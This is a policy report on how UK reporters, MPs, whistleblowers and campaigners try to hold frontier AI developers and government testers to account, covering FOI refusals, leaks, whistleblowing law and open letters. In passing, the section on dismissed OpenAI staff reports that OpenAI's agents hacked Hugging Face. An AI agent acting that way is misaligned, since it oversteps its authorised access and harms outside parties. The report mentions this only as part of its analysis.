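| Exemption | What it might protect | Does the Act require a public interest test? |
|---|---|---|
| Security bodies (section 23) | Information from MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, or about their work | No |
| National security (section 24) | Details of how a model could help an attacker | Yes |
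| International relations (section 27) | Discussions with Washington about which models AISI may test | Yes |
| Government policy (section 35) | Advice to ministers on whether to legislate | Yes |
| Personal data (section 40) | Names of junior staff and outside researchers | Not usually |
| Confidence (section 41) | Documents a developer supplied on the understanding that they would stay secret | No, but a court can allow a breach of confidence in the public interest |
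| Commercial interests (section 43) | A developer's plans for unreleased products | Yes |

Where the public interest test applies, the department must release the information unless the case for secrecy outweighs the case for disclosure, so in principle an even balance favours the reporter. But the department is the first to apply the test, and the documents would often embarrass it.

In a typical case, DSIT's *Response* (2025) released some of the briefings and notes requested on Kyle's 2024 meetings with technology companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and withheld the rest under seven exemptions. DSIT cited public trust and better debate about AI policy as reasons to disclose the material. It also argued that disclosure would make officials speak less frankly and companies reluctant to share commercial details, and that hostile actors could combine harmless-looking facts to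 identify a company's weaknesses (the "mosaic effect"). It decided every public interest test in favour of withholding the material. Most of its reasons for doing so would apply to almost any meeting between a minister and a technology company.

AISI's findings might be slightly easier to obtain than a developer's documents, because the confidence exemption covers information that a public body received from someone else, and AISI produces its test results itself. The department could still argue that the results reveal something the developer disclosed in confidence, or that releasing them would help hackers.

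A requester who is refused first asks the department to review its own decision, then complains to the ICO, and can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. A further appeal, on points of law, goes to the Upper Tribunal. The requester doesn't need a lawyer, but the process can take a very long time. In *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor* (published by The National Archives), a case about Home Office reports, the requester asked for an internal review in July 2024 and received the result at the end of January 2025. A news story about a frontier model delayed that long would probably appear after two or three newer models had been released.

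### Peter Kyle's ChatGPT records

The best-known success was a request for a minister's ChatGPT history. Chris Stokel-Walker, a reporter for New Scientist, asked for Kyle's in early 2025. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that earlier attempts to get ministers' search histories had failed because a search does not produce new information in the way that a conversation with a chatbot does.

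DSIT's *FOI2025-00038* (2025) records a request on 14 January for a complete export of Kyle's account. The department refused it in February, saying that extracting the relevant information would exceed the £600 limit. DSIT also refused New Scientist's first request because the history would have included personal conversations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025). The magazine then asked only for conversations Kyle had as a minister, and DSIT released them in March.

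UKTN's *Tech secretary turns to ChatGPT for advice on AI, podcasts and quantum* (2025) reports that Kyle had asked the chatbot why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The questions were harmless, but the release established that a minister's official conversations with a chatbot could be public records. It also showed that the minister responsible for regulating OpenAI was using its product for advice on AI policy, though it did not reveal how OpenAI built or tested that product.

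Others soon tried to repeat this success. On 10 April, DSIT's *Response* (2025) to a request for four other ministers' chatbot conversations confirmed that the department held such records, but refused to release them because it considered the request vexatious. DSIT gave the same reason for withholding internal emails and messages about New Scientist's article. Departments also told New Scientist that they did not keep records of what staff typed into Redbox, a chatbot for civil servants. Jon Baines, a data protection specialist quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025), found this surprising, since good practice can require departments to keep records that have influenced policy.

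Chatbots may now be making freedom of information requests less likely to succeed. Markson (2026), in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*, reports that requests to central government have reached a record high. Officials say AI tools are producing longer requests, some of which misquote the law. The extra work for the same staff slows replies and gives departments more reason to call a large request burdensome.

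### What the government has refused to release

The longest-running refusal to release information about a technology company's access to ministers concerns Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. On 27 September 2024, someone asked DSIT about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment in Britain. DSIT's *Response* (2024) released part of the information four weeks later. The requester apparently took the rest to the ICO, whose *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) decided in DSIT's favour in December 2025, more than 14 months after the request. It accepted that publication could harm Amazon's or the government's commercial interests and the effective conduct of public affairs.

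A similar request to the Treasury also failed, according to the ICO's *HM Treasury* (2026), but the Treasury released more information at internal review and again during the ICO's investigation. Requesters who persist can therefore obtain information even if they formally lose.

Few published refusals concern AISI itself. In one mild example, a requester asked in September 2024 who would attend its conference on safety frameworks in San Francisco. DSIT's *Response* (2024) described the main audience as staff of the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, but withheld individual guests' names as personal data. The department answered within a week.

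A freedom of information decision about asylum tools is a better guide to what would happen if someone asked for AISI's test results. The Home Office had piloted AI tools for processing asylum applications, and someone requested its evaluation. In June 2026 the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) allowed the department to withhold it, both as policy advice and as information given in confidence. The case for publication was arguably stronger than it would be for tests of an unreleased commercial model, because the government was testing the tools on people's applications for protection.

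The ICO's *Department for Business & Trade (DBT)* (2025) rejected the department's use of the policy exemption in a dispute about a minister's meetings with Anduril, an American company that makes AI-controlled weapons. The department could still withhold information as confidential or commercially sensitive. Officials can refuse to disclose even basic facts. Army Technology, a trade publication, asked for the name of the AI program helping to analyse submissions to the government's defence review but did not receive it.

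Freedom of information has worked better for scrutinising the officials and advisers who deal with AI companies. In 2024 a requester asked for the declared interests of Matt Clifford, who was advising the government on AI. DSIT's *Response* (2024) led to their publication, although the department withheld the value of his shareholdings. Two years later the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked about Clifford's role at Anthropic, a question that depends on outsiders being able to see such interests.

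### From a leak to an official answer

Confidential sources can tell a reporter within days what a department would refuse to release. A court will order a journalist to name a source only if that is necessary for justice, national security or the prevention of crime. Employees who talk to the press risk losing their jobs, and the law protects them less than it protects journalists.

The Mythos 5.1 story shows how the government's answers changed once a newspaper had the facts. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on such access because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Westminster Brief, which reproduced the answer. Yet Westminster Brief also records that in June a minister volunteered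 the news of AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable, so ministers were evidently willing to discuss access when the news was good.

The Financial Times report on Mythos 5.1 prompted Sir Ed Davey's question to Andy Burnham on 9 September, but neither Burnham's reply nor the Cabinet Office's statement to ITPro confirmed or denied the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the government did not criticise Anthropic directly. It added that the European Union's cybersecurity agency had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 and, like AISI, did not have Mythos 5.1.

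The government first gave a direct answer in a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to the Business Committee, which Kelly reported on 25 September. It had previously refused to discuss access, but the letter confirmed a specific failure, a little over two weeks after the question in the Commons. A freedom of information request sent on the day of the launch, 1 September, would not yet have been due a reply.

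A second leak, this time to Politico, revealed the most likely reason for the missed test, the White House request. No parliamentary answer had disclosed it. The leaks did not get AISI access to the model, which shows how little publicity can do when a company's own government has asked it not to cooperate.

A later exchange was much less productive. On 30 November the Conservative MP David Reed asked the Foreign Office whether it had spoken to the Americans about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and about proposals to let the US government halt AI development temporarily. In his reply, published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister Chris Elmore wrote about a G7 meeting, AISI's "strong relationships" with developers and Burnham's plans for the G20, but did not say whether either subject had come up. Elmore only had to send a written reply by a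 deadline, whereas De Zoete had faced a committee that could call him to give evidence in public and did so within weeks.

### The risk of a libel claim

Before publishing a leak, an editor has to consider whether the company might sue. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a company must show that the article caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. The publisher then has to prove that the allegation is substantially true or rely on another defence, such as a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest. This is difficult if the evidence comes from a source who cannot safely appear in court.

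The cost of defending a claim can matter more than the damages. Arron Banks, who had funded a campaign to leave the European Union, sued the journalist Carole Cadwalladr over remarks about his relationship with Russia. He sued her personally rather than a newspaper with its own lawyers. She won at trial in 2022 with a public interest defence, but the Court of Appeal partly reversed the result in 2023. The damages were £35,000, while her share of Banks's legal costs was reportedly around £1 million.

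Cadwalladr had earlier led the reporting on Cambridge Analytica, and Facebook threatened to sue her newspaper, the Observer, the day before the main story appeared in 2018. The Observer published anyway, but a small news site might not have, especially without insurance. Parliament has since given courts a way to dismiss abusive lawsuits against publishers early, but only in cases about economic crime. A lawsuit over an article about a model's safety tests would not normally qualify.

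Nobody can measure how much reporting the threat of legal action prevents, because paragraphs that lawyers remove before publication leave no public trace. A developer preparing to sell shares or win government contracts could more easily show that a damaging article had cost it money. But suing could force it to disclose documents, including the internal test results it least wants to publish.

### News publishers that sell to AI companies

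Several publishers that cover AI developers also earn money from them. Axel Springer, the German company that owns Politico, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2023. The Financial Times signed one in April 2024, and News Corp, which owns The Times and The Sun, did so in May. Future, which owns ITPro, signed in December 2024, and the Guardian signed in February 2025. These deals typically let OpenAI use articles in ChatGPT's answers, with links to the originals. An editor might hesitate to offend a company that pays for the newspaper's work, or might give it the benefit of the doubt more often.

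The publishers have defended the deals mainly as fair payment. John Ridding, then the Financial Times' chief executive, said it was right for AI platforms to pay publishers for their material. Keith Underwood of Guardian Media Group said the Guardian's deal recognised the value of its journalism and would bring it new readers. Neither statement addresses the risk to editorial independence. Vox Media, an American publisher that also has a deal with OpenAI, addresses this risk more directly. In a note on relevant articles, it discloses the deal and states that its reporting remains independent.

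Their published coverage gives the publishers some support. Six months after its deal, the Guardian reported that Kyle and Altman had discussed giving everyone in Britain access to the paid version of ChatGPT, at a possible cost of £2 billion. The story was awkward for OpenAI, and the official list of ministers' meetings would not have revealed it. Politico's report on the White House request concerned OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The Financial Times' report on Mythos 5.1 is weaker evidence, because it embarrassed a competitor of the newspaper's commercial partner.

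Publishers without a deal also have conflicts of interest. British newspapers campaigned against the government's copyright plans in 2025 while reporting on them, and they stood to gain if AI companies had to pay for articles. A hostile story about a developer may therefore not be disinterested. Readers could judge these conflicts better if they knew how much each publisher receives and on what conditions, but the contracts are between private companies, so nobody can obtain them with a freedom of information request.

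## Whistleblowers and the law that protects them

Much of the evidence about a model's safety comes from work done before its release, and usually only the developer's staff have seen it. They know how the model behaved in internal tests, which warnings managers overruled and how much time the launch date left for safety work. AISI sees some of this when a company invites it, but reporters and MPs see very little unless an employee talks to them. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 gives such an employee some protection against dismissal and other retaliation.

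Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, cite research finding that companies detect and correct problems faster after whistleblowing than after outside monitoring. They think insiders matter even more in AI, because judging a system's risks often takes close familiarity with it. They also quote AI employees from an anonymous survey. One expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another knew of no way to report to a government, and believed that doing so would have broken a confidentiality agreement. A few quotations can't show how common these fears are, and the organisations behind the paper want stronger protection. But the second employee's belief would have been at least partly wrong in Britain, where workers cannot sign away their right to make a protected disclosure.

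### Which workers and disclosures the Act covers

The 1998 Act added its rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996, and they apply in England, Wales and Scotland. They protect an engineer at the London office of an American AI developer if she is an employee, an agency worker or a trainee, even if Californian law governs her contract. They do not generally protect volunteers, non-executive directors or people in business on their own account. A freelance expert whom the developer pays to attack its model before release might therefore have no protection.

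The engineer must disclose information, not just an opinion. She must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it shows a listed type of wrongdoing, which may be past, present or likely. *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, lists criminal offences, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to someone's health or safety, environmental damage, sexual harassment, and deliberate concealment of any of these. She is still protected if she turns out to be mistaken, as long as her belief was reasonable. MyLawyer's *What qualifies as disclosure?* explains that she does not have to prove good motives, although a tribunal can cut her compensation by up to 25% if she acted in bad faith, for example out of a grudge.

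The conditions become stricter the further the information travels from the employer:

| Whom the worker tells | Extra conditions |
|---|---|
| A lawyer, to get legal advice | None |
| The employer | None |
| A prescribed person (an official body named in law to receive such reports) | She reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that body's field |
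| The press or anyone else | She reasonably believes that the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably in the circumstances. She must also have already told the employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably expect retaliation, or (if no prescribed person covers the matter) reasonably expect the employer to hide the evidence |
| The press or anyone else, about an exceptionally serious failure | As in the row above, but without the last sentence |

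When a tribunal decides whether a worker acted reasonably in going to the press, it considers whom she told, how serious the problem was and what the employer had done about any earlier report. An engineer who gave one reporter a test result would have a better case than one who posted the same result online, where criminals could use it.

### A dangerous model that breaks no law

Suppose the engineer's tests show that a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and her managers intend to release the model anyway. No British law forbids the release. Many American whistleblowing laws would not help her, because they protect only people who report lawbreaking. British whistleblowing law also covers reports of danger to health or safety, even when no offence is involved. The danger can be to "any individual", so she can rely on danger to the public as well as to her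 colleagues, and she need not identify a victim.

The main difficulty is the word "likely". In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that it meant more probable than not. If a tribunal required an epidemic to be more probable than not, an engineer who put the risk at 5% would lose. However, the Act requires only that someone's safety is likely to be *endangered*, and a company can endanger people even if it will probably never hurt anyone. This second reading seems better for a model that could help to make a virus, but the engineer could not be sure a tribunal would adopt it when she decided whether to speak.

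An engineer who reported that a model could empty bank accounts, but not physically endanger anyone, could not rely on the ground of danger to health or safety. She would need to point to an offence or a breach of a legal obligation. Breaches of foreign law also count, and foreign law may help her more than British law on AI does. If her employer ignored its duty under the European Union's AI Act to assess and reduce severe risks, she could rely on that breach in a British tribunal.

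She would be safest telling her manager first, preferably in writing. This would also make it easier to justify going to the press later. Finding the right outside body is harder. Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* identifies no prescribed person specifically for the technology sector. The accountancy firm's research found that public administration, health and financial services accounted for 96% of qualifying disclosures to prescribed persons. The ICO could receive a report about misuse of personal data, but the virus would be outside its remit.

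The best available choice might be the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers* confirms that workers can make protected disclosures to HSE, whose remit includes danger to the public from work activities. The engineer could argue that training and releasing a model is such an activity. But HSE's inspectors are more used to factories and building sites, and would probably have to ask AISI what the test results meant. She could also write to an MP, since MPs are prescribed persons for any matter on the official list.

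AISI is not a regulator, so telling it would presumably count as telling "anyone else". The engineer would therefore take a greater legal risk by going to the public body that best understands her evidence than by going to one that would need help to understand it. If no prescribed person covers the danger and she reasonably expects a cover-up, she can go straight to the press. She could also argue that helping someone start an epidemic is an exceptionally serious failure, but a tribunal would rule on that only after she had spoken, and perhaps after she had lost her job.

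AISI's staff have less freedom to blow the whistle, because the Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, such as one that breaks the Official Secrets Act.

### What a tribunal can award

If the developer dismisses the engineer mainly because of a protected disclosure, the dismissal is automatically unfair. She can claim from her first day in the job, and the usual cap on compensation does not apply, according to Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026). A worker can also claim for lesser retaliation, such as a demotion. Within seven days of a dismissal, an employee can ask the tribunal for interim relief, an order that the employer take her back or keep paying her until the case is decided.

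The hardest question is usually why the employer acted. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the Court of Appeal accepted that an employer can lawfully dismiss someone for how they raised a concern, if that is genuinely separate from the concern itself. An AI developer could argue that it dismissed an engineer for copying secret files, not for reporting what they contained. Even if she wins, the tribunal cannot make the company investigate her warning or withdraw the model.

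A confidentiality clause is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. It remains valid for everything else, so an AI company could still sue a worker for giving a rival its training methods. A promise not to criticise the company might remain binding when the worker is only expressing an opinion. If the company sued in California, a judge there would not necessarily apply the British rule.

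### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The best-known insider warning of 2026 disclosed few new facts. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

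Coxon is a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics and specialised in training new models on very large amounts of data. He had left OpenAI earlier that year because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people across a wide range of tasks without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown (Reporter.gr, *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). He thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

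Coxon's warning was persuasive partly because a senior colleague agreed with it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. According to LBC, Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's estimate and Coxon's forecast show that such fears were not limited to the company's critics, though neither is evidence of a particular failure. The former Cabinet minister Darren Jones responded by calling for an international treaty.

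Coxon's warning might have been too general to qualify for protection under British whistleblowing law. A tribunal would look for information about a danger, such as a failed test or a safeguard that managers had removed, and might treat a prediction about the whole industry as opinion. Coxon had already given up his job, so he may have had little use for that protection, but an employee who wanted to stay at Anthropic would have had to be more specific.

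*Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reported a week later that Parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence. Coxon was not among the witnesses on 13 October, but he appeared before the New York City Council that month. The Indian Express reports that he told the council AI companies had a start-up mindset of "Move fast, break things, fix them later", which he thought was fine for a photo-sharing app but not for the most powerful technology ever built.

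### What the former employees told MPs

Four witnesses, Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving, opened the Business Committee's October hearing, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Koopman (2026) reports in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* that a former OpenAI researcher told MPs the companies were taking "catastrophically high" risks and described an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5%. That estimate was one person's guess, reported second-hand. The witnesses could speak with more authority about why people inside the companies keep such fears to themselves.

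The Society for Computers & Law reports that the witnesses mentioned commercial pressure as well as restrictive contracts and money. Coxon had similarly said that companies competing with each other and with Chinese developers would inevitably compromise on safety.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned if he did not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblowing laws did not help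 because many of the risks were not yet illegal.

British law would have solved only part of Kokotajlo's problem. It would have made the promise void where it prevented a protected disclosure. But the Act protects a worker from retaliation only if she has made a disclosure, not if she has only said that she might. A company that withholds shares because a departing employee will not promise to keep quiet has arguably not punished any disclosure.

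### The companies' replies and reporting policies

Lord Booth-Smith told MPs at the hearing that Anthropic had "rigorous" safety processes but was learning as it went, LBC reports. OpenAI said it was not racing to the bottom. Neither statement addressed how a company treats an employee who thinks its safety processes have failed.

OpenAI faced that question more directly in a dispute that began about two weeks earlier, when it dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and two had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive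 information. Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the reason a pretext. OpenAI said it agreed with the former employees' safety recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Only OpenAI has the records of what the three shared and how it treated other staff who did the same. A tribunal could order the company to produce those records. Meanwhile, the three say their dismissal is discouraging former colleagues from speaking.

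Developers have internal routes for complaints. In October 2024, OpenAI published a "Raising Concerns Policy" that gives staff a hotline and tells them they can also report to government agencies. The same month, Anthropic promised in its safety policy to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. These promises are useful, but a hotline that goes to the company's own managers is of limited use to someone who disagrees with those managers about a release. Wilson and colleagues also point out that OpenAI says it does not "prohibit" reports to law enforcement, which is not clearly a promise not to punish staff who make them.

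### California and the European Union

SB 53, a California law for AI developers, has been in force since January 2026. A developer may not stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so, even if the company has broken no law. The employee must reasonably believe there is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. For this purpose, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage to property.

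California's SB 53 has two advantages over British law. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. And once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the most serious risks. An engineer who noticed the danger while working on something else would have a better claim under British law. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to the press, and it probably would not help staff outside California.

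The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People who work for a developer can use it to send evidence and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblowing rules have protected people who report breaches of the Act. These rules cover contractors, volunteers and job applicants, and require an employer to prove that it did not retaliate. They do not protect people who report a danger that breaches no EU law, but the Act's duty to assess and reduce severe risks makes such cases less common.

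The London engineer could also use the EU channel to report to the AI Office, which has the power to act on her evidence. But the AI Office is not a prescribed person in Britain, so if her employer identified and dismissed her, a British tribunal would judge her disclosure by the stricter conditions that apply to telling the press.

### The reform proposals and the objections to them

The government opened a consultation on whistleblowing law on 12 October 2026, the day before the hearing. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026). Several of its proposals would affect staff at AI developers, but ministers have not committed to any of them.

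The most relevant proposal would extend or clarify the list of wrongdoing to cover AI. Stephenson Harwood report that the government mentions frontier models and possible risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. The existing list already covers danger to life, so the change would mainly help someone who reports a different risk, such as a model that could cripple a payments network. A clear reference to AI might also reassure employees who cannot afford legal advice.

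Ministers are also considering whether to drop the requirement that workers who report to a prescribed person believe their information is substantially true. This would help an engineer who has seen one alarming result but not the full evaluation. The law firm Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) notes the objection that the change could encourage speculative allegations and give regulators more work. The objection has some merit in AI, where a single test can mislead. But a regulator can discard a weak report fairly easily, and the worker would still need a reasonable belief in the danger.

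Neither change would give the engineer a suitable body to report to. The consultation asks whether to add more prescribed persons, and raises the idea of a central whistleblowing body that would receive reports and pass them on. The government is not persuaded that such a body is necessary, according to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026). One alternative is an AI tool to help workers find the right prescribed person, but Britain has no frontier AI regulator to which it could direct them. Ministers could add AISI to the list of prescribed persons. Its staff would understand the reports, but developers might show less to an institute that also collected complaints against them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards and proposed a separate AI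 regulator, which would avoid that conflict.

Private employers with 50 or more staff might also have to maintain a proper whistleblowing procedure and follow up reports, or face civil penalties. Stephenson Harwood note that this would cost employers money and reduce their flexibility. That argument is stronger for a small manufacturer than for a frontier developer, which must already run a more demanding system in California. Other proposals would give dismissed employees 14 days instead of seven to seek interim relief, and could extend protection to some self-employed people, perhaps including outside testers of AI models.

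Companies also worry about trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that a worker can often report that a test found a serious danger without explaining how the model works, and can give any secret details only to the authorities. This is a good answer for reports to a regulator but a weaker one for disclosures to the press, so companies have their own reason to want a trusted official channel.

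The consultation's most contentious proposal would let the Serious Fraud Office pay people who report economic crime. In *'Moral hazard'*, Ward-Brennan (2026) reports lawyers' warnings that rewards could backfire. For example, an employee might let a fraud grow in the hope of a larger payment. The scheme would cover AI safety concerns only if the company had also committed an economic crime, such as defrauding investors about its tests. Britain also could not easily copy New York's proposal to share fines with AI whistleblowers, because it has no frontier AI law under which to fine anyone.

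## Campaigns, protests and open letters

Most campaigners do not have the inside evidence that an AI developer's employees can reveal at the risk of their jobs, and they have no legal right to obtain it. They rely on public material, such as company promises, manifesto commitments and opinion polls, and try to make it embarrassing for companies to ignore their promises and for politicians to do nothing.

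Three groups organise most of the campaigning about frontier AI in Britain. PauseAI, an international movement founded in 2023, wants companies to stop developing more capable models. ControlAI, a British non-profit, lobbies for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Pull the Plug, which joined its first big march in February 2026, wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about AI. Other organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Foxglove, concentrate on harm that AI already causes.

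### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety document. Nine days later Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said that the company had tested the model but considered the release "experimental", and would publish a model card at the full launch. TIME reports that Google had by then offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with test results. It mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them or disclose whether AISI was among them.

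PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argues that Google broke two of the commitments it signed at Seoul. Under commitment I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, they explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing them. The complaint under commitment I is fairly weak, because Google said it had tested the model before release, and PauseAI accuses it only of violating the spirit of that promise. The complaint under commitment VIII is much stronger, because a company can keep that promise by saying that no government was involved, and Google did not say even that when Fortune asked in April.

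Asked in July 2025 to assess Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She welcomed the company's latest safety framework but did not say whether it had complied.

PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis on 29 August. Its volunteers had emailed their own representatives asking them to sign. Press reports gave the number of signatories as 60, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. Only 14 of them were MPs. Another 22 sat in the House of Lords, and 27 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have no power over AI companies' safety testing. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google DeepMind to do three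 things:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests

Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments". It belatedly admitted that AISI had received the model only after the release, and gave TIME the names of three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The letter very probably prompted both disclosures, since they came as the letter was published.

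Other developers had arguably behaved worse. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released that July. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind was nearby. This made tactical sense, since a company with a London headquarters has more reason to care what British politicians think. But such a campaign puts the most pressure on the developer that is easiest to reach, whether or not it is the worst offender.

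#### Whether Google changed its conduct

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. It called the release a "preview", as it had with an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this time the detailed safety report was available at launch. The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform* already quoted from it. AISI had early access to the model. The following month, Google DeepMind (2025) said the same three private testers had worked on Gemini 3.

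The improvement was incomplete. In its sections on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside testers' findings but identifies the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)". They had tested a similar earlier version of the model. The report does not give the dates the letter asked for. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review of the next update, called the update's model card "thin".

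The letter may have had little to do with the faster publication. In July 2025, before the letter, Google had said it would sign the European Union's code of practice, under which developers send the AI Office a safety report on each of their most advanced models. In September California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety summary when they release a new frontier model and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. These requirements are close to what Google promised at Seoul, but companies that don't comply can be fined.

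### ControlAI's briefings of MPs and peers

ControlAI relies mainly on private meetings. Its staff write to parliamentarians they have never met, offer a briefing on the risk of human extinction, and then ask them to sign a public statement. It later encourages supporters to speak in debates or propose amendments. The most detailed figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. About three advisers held more than 160 meetings in 16 months, and nearly half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after meeting them. Both writers belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft, so their praise for the campaign deserves some caution. The number of signatures is easier to check because ControlAI publishes the names.

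By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. In August, ControlAI's website *Superintelligent AI* gave the total as "over 125". The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7% of MPs had signed.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than the group's own policy. It notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, while superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A signatory could therefore want AISI's tests to be compulsory and still oppose a ban on superintelligence. The promise was in Labour's manifesto,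 so Labour MPs who signed were only asking ministers to carry it out.

A letter of 11 September 2026 asking Andy Burnham to back the Artificial Superintelligence Bill is a better measure of support for a ban. ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter, including 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied within days that the bill was not the right approach, which left the bill little chance of becoming law.

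ControlAI has also worked on amendments. In March 2026 Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a similar "kill switch" in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea.

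Backbenchers are easier to meet than ministers but have much less power. From official records, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies that are investing in Britain, but this gap in access helps explain how ControlAI could collect so many signatures without changing the government's position.

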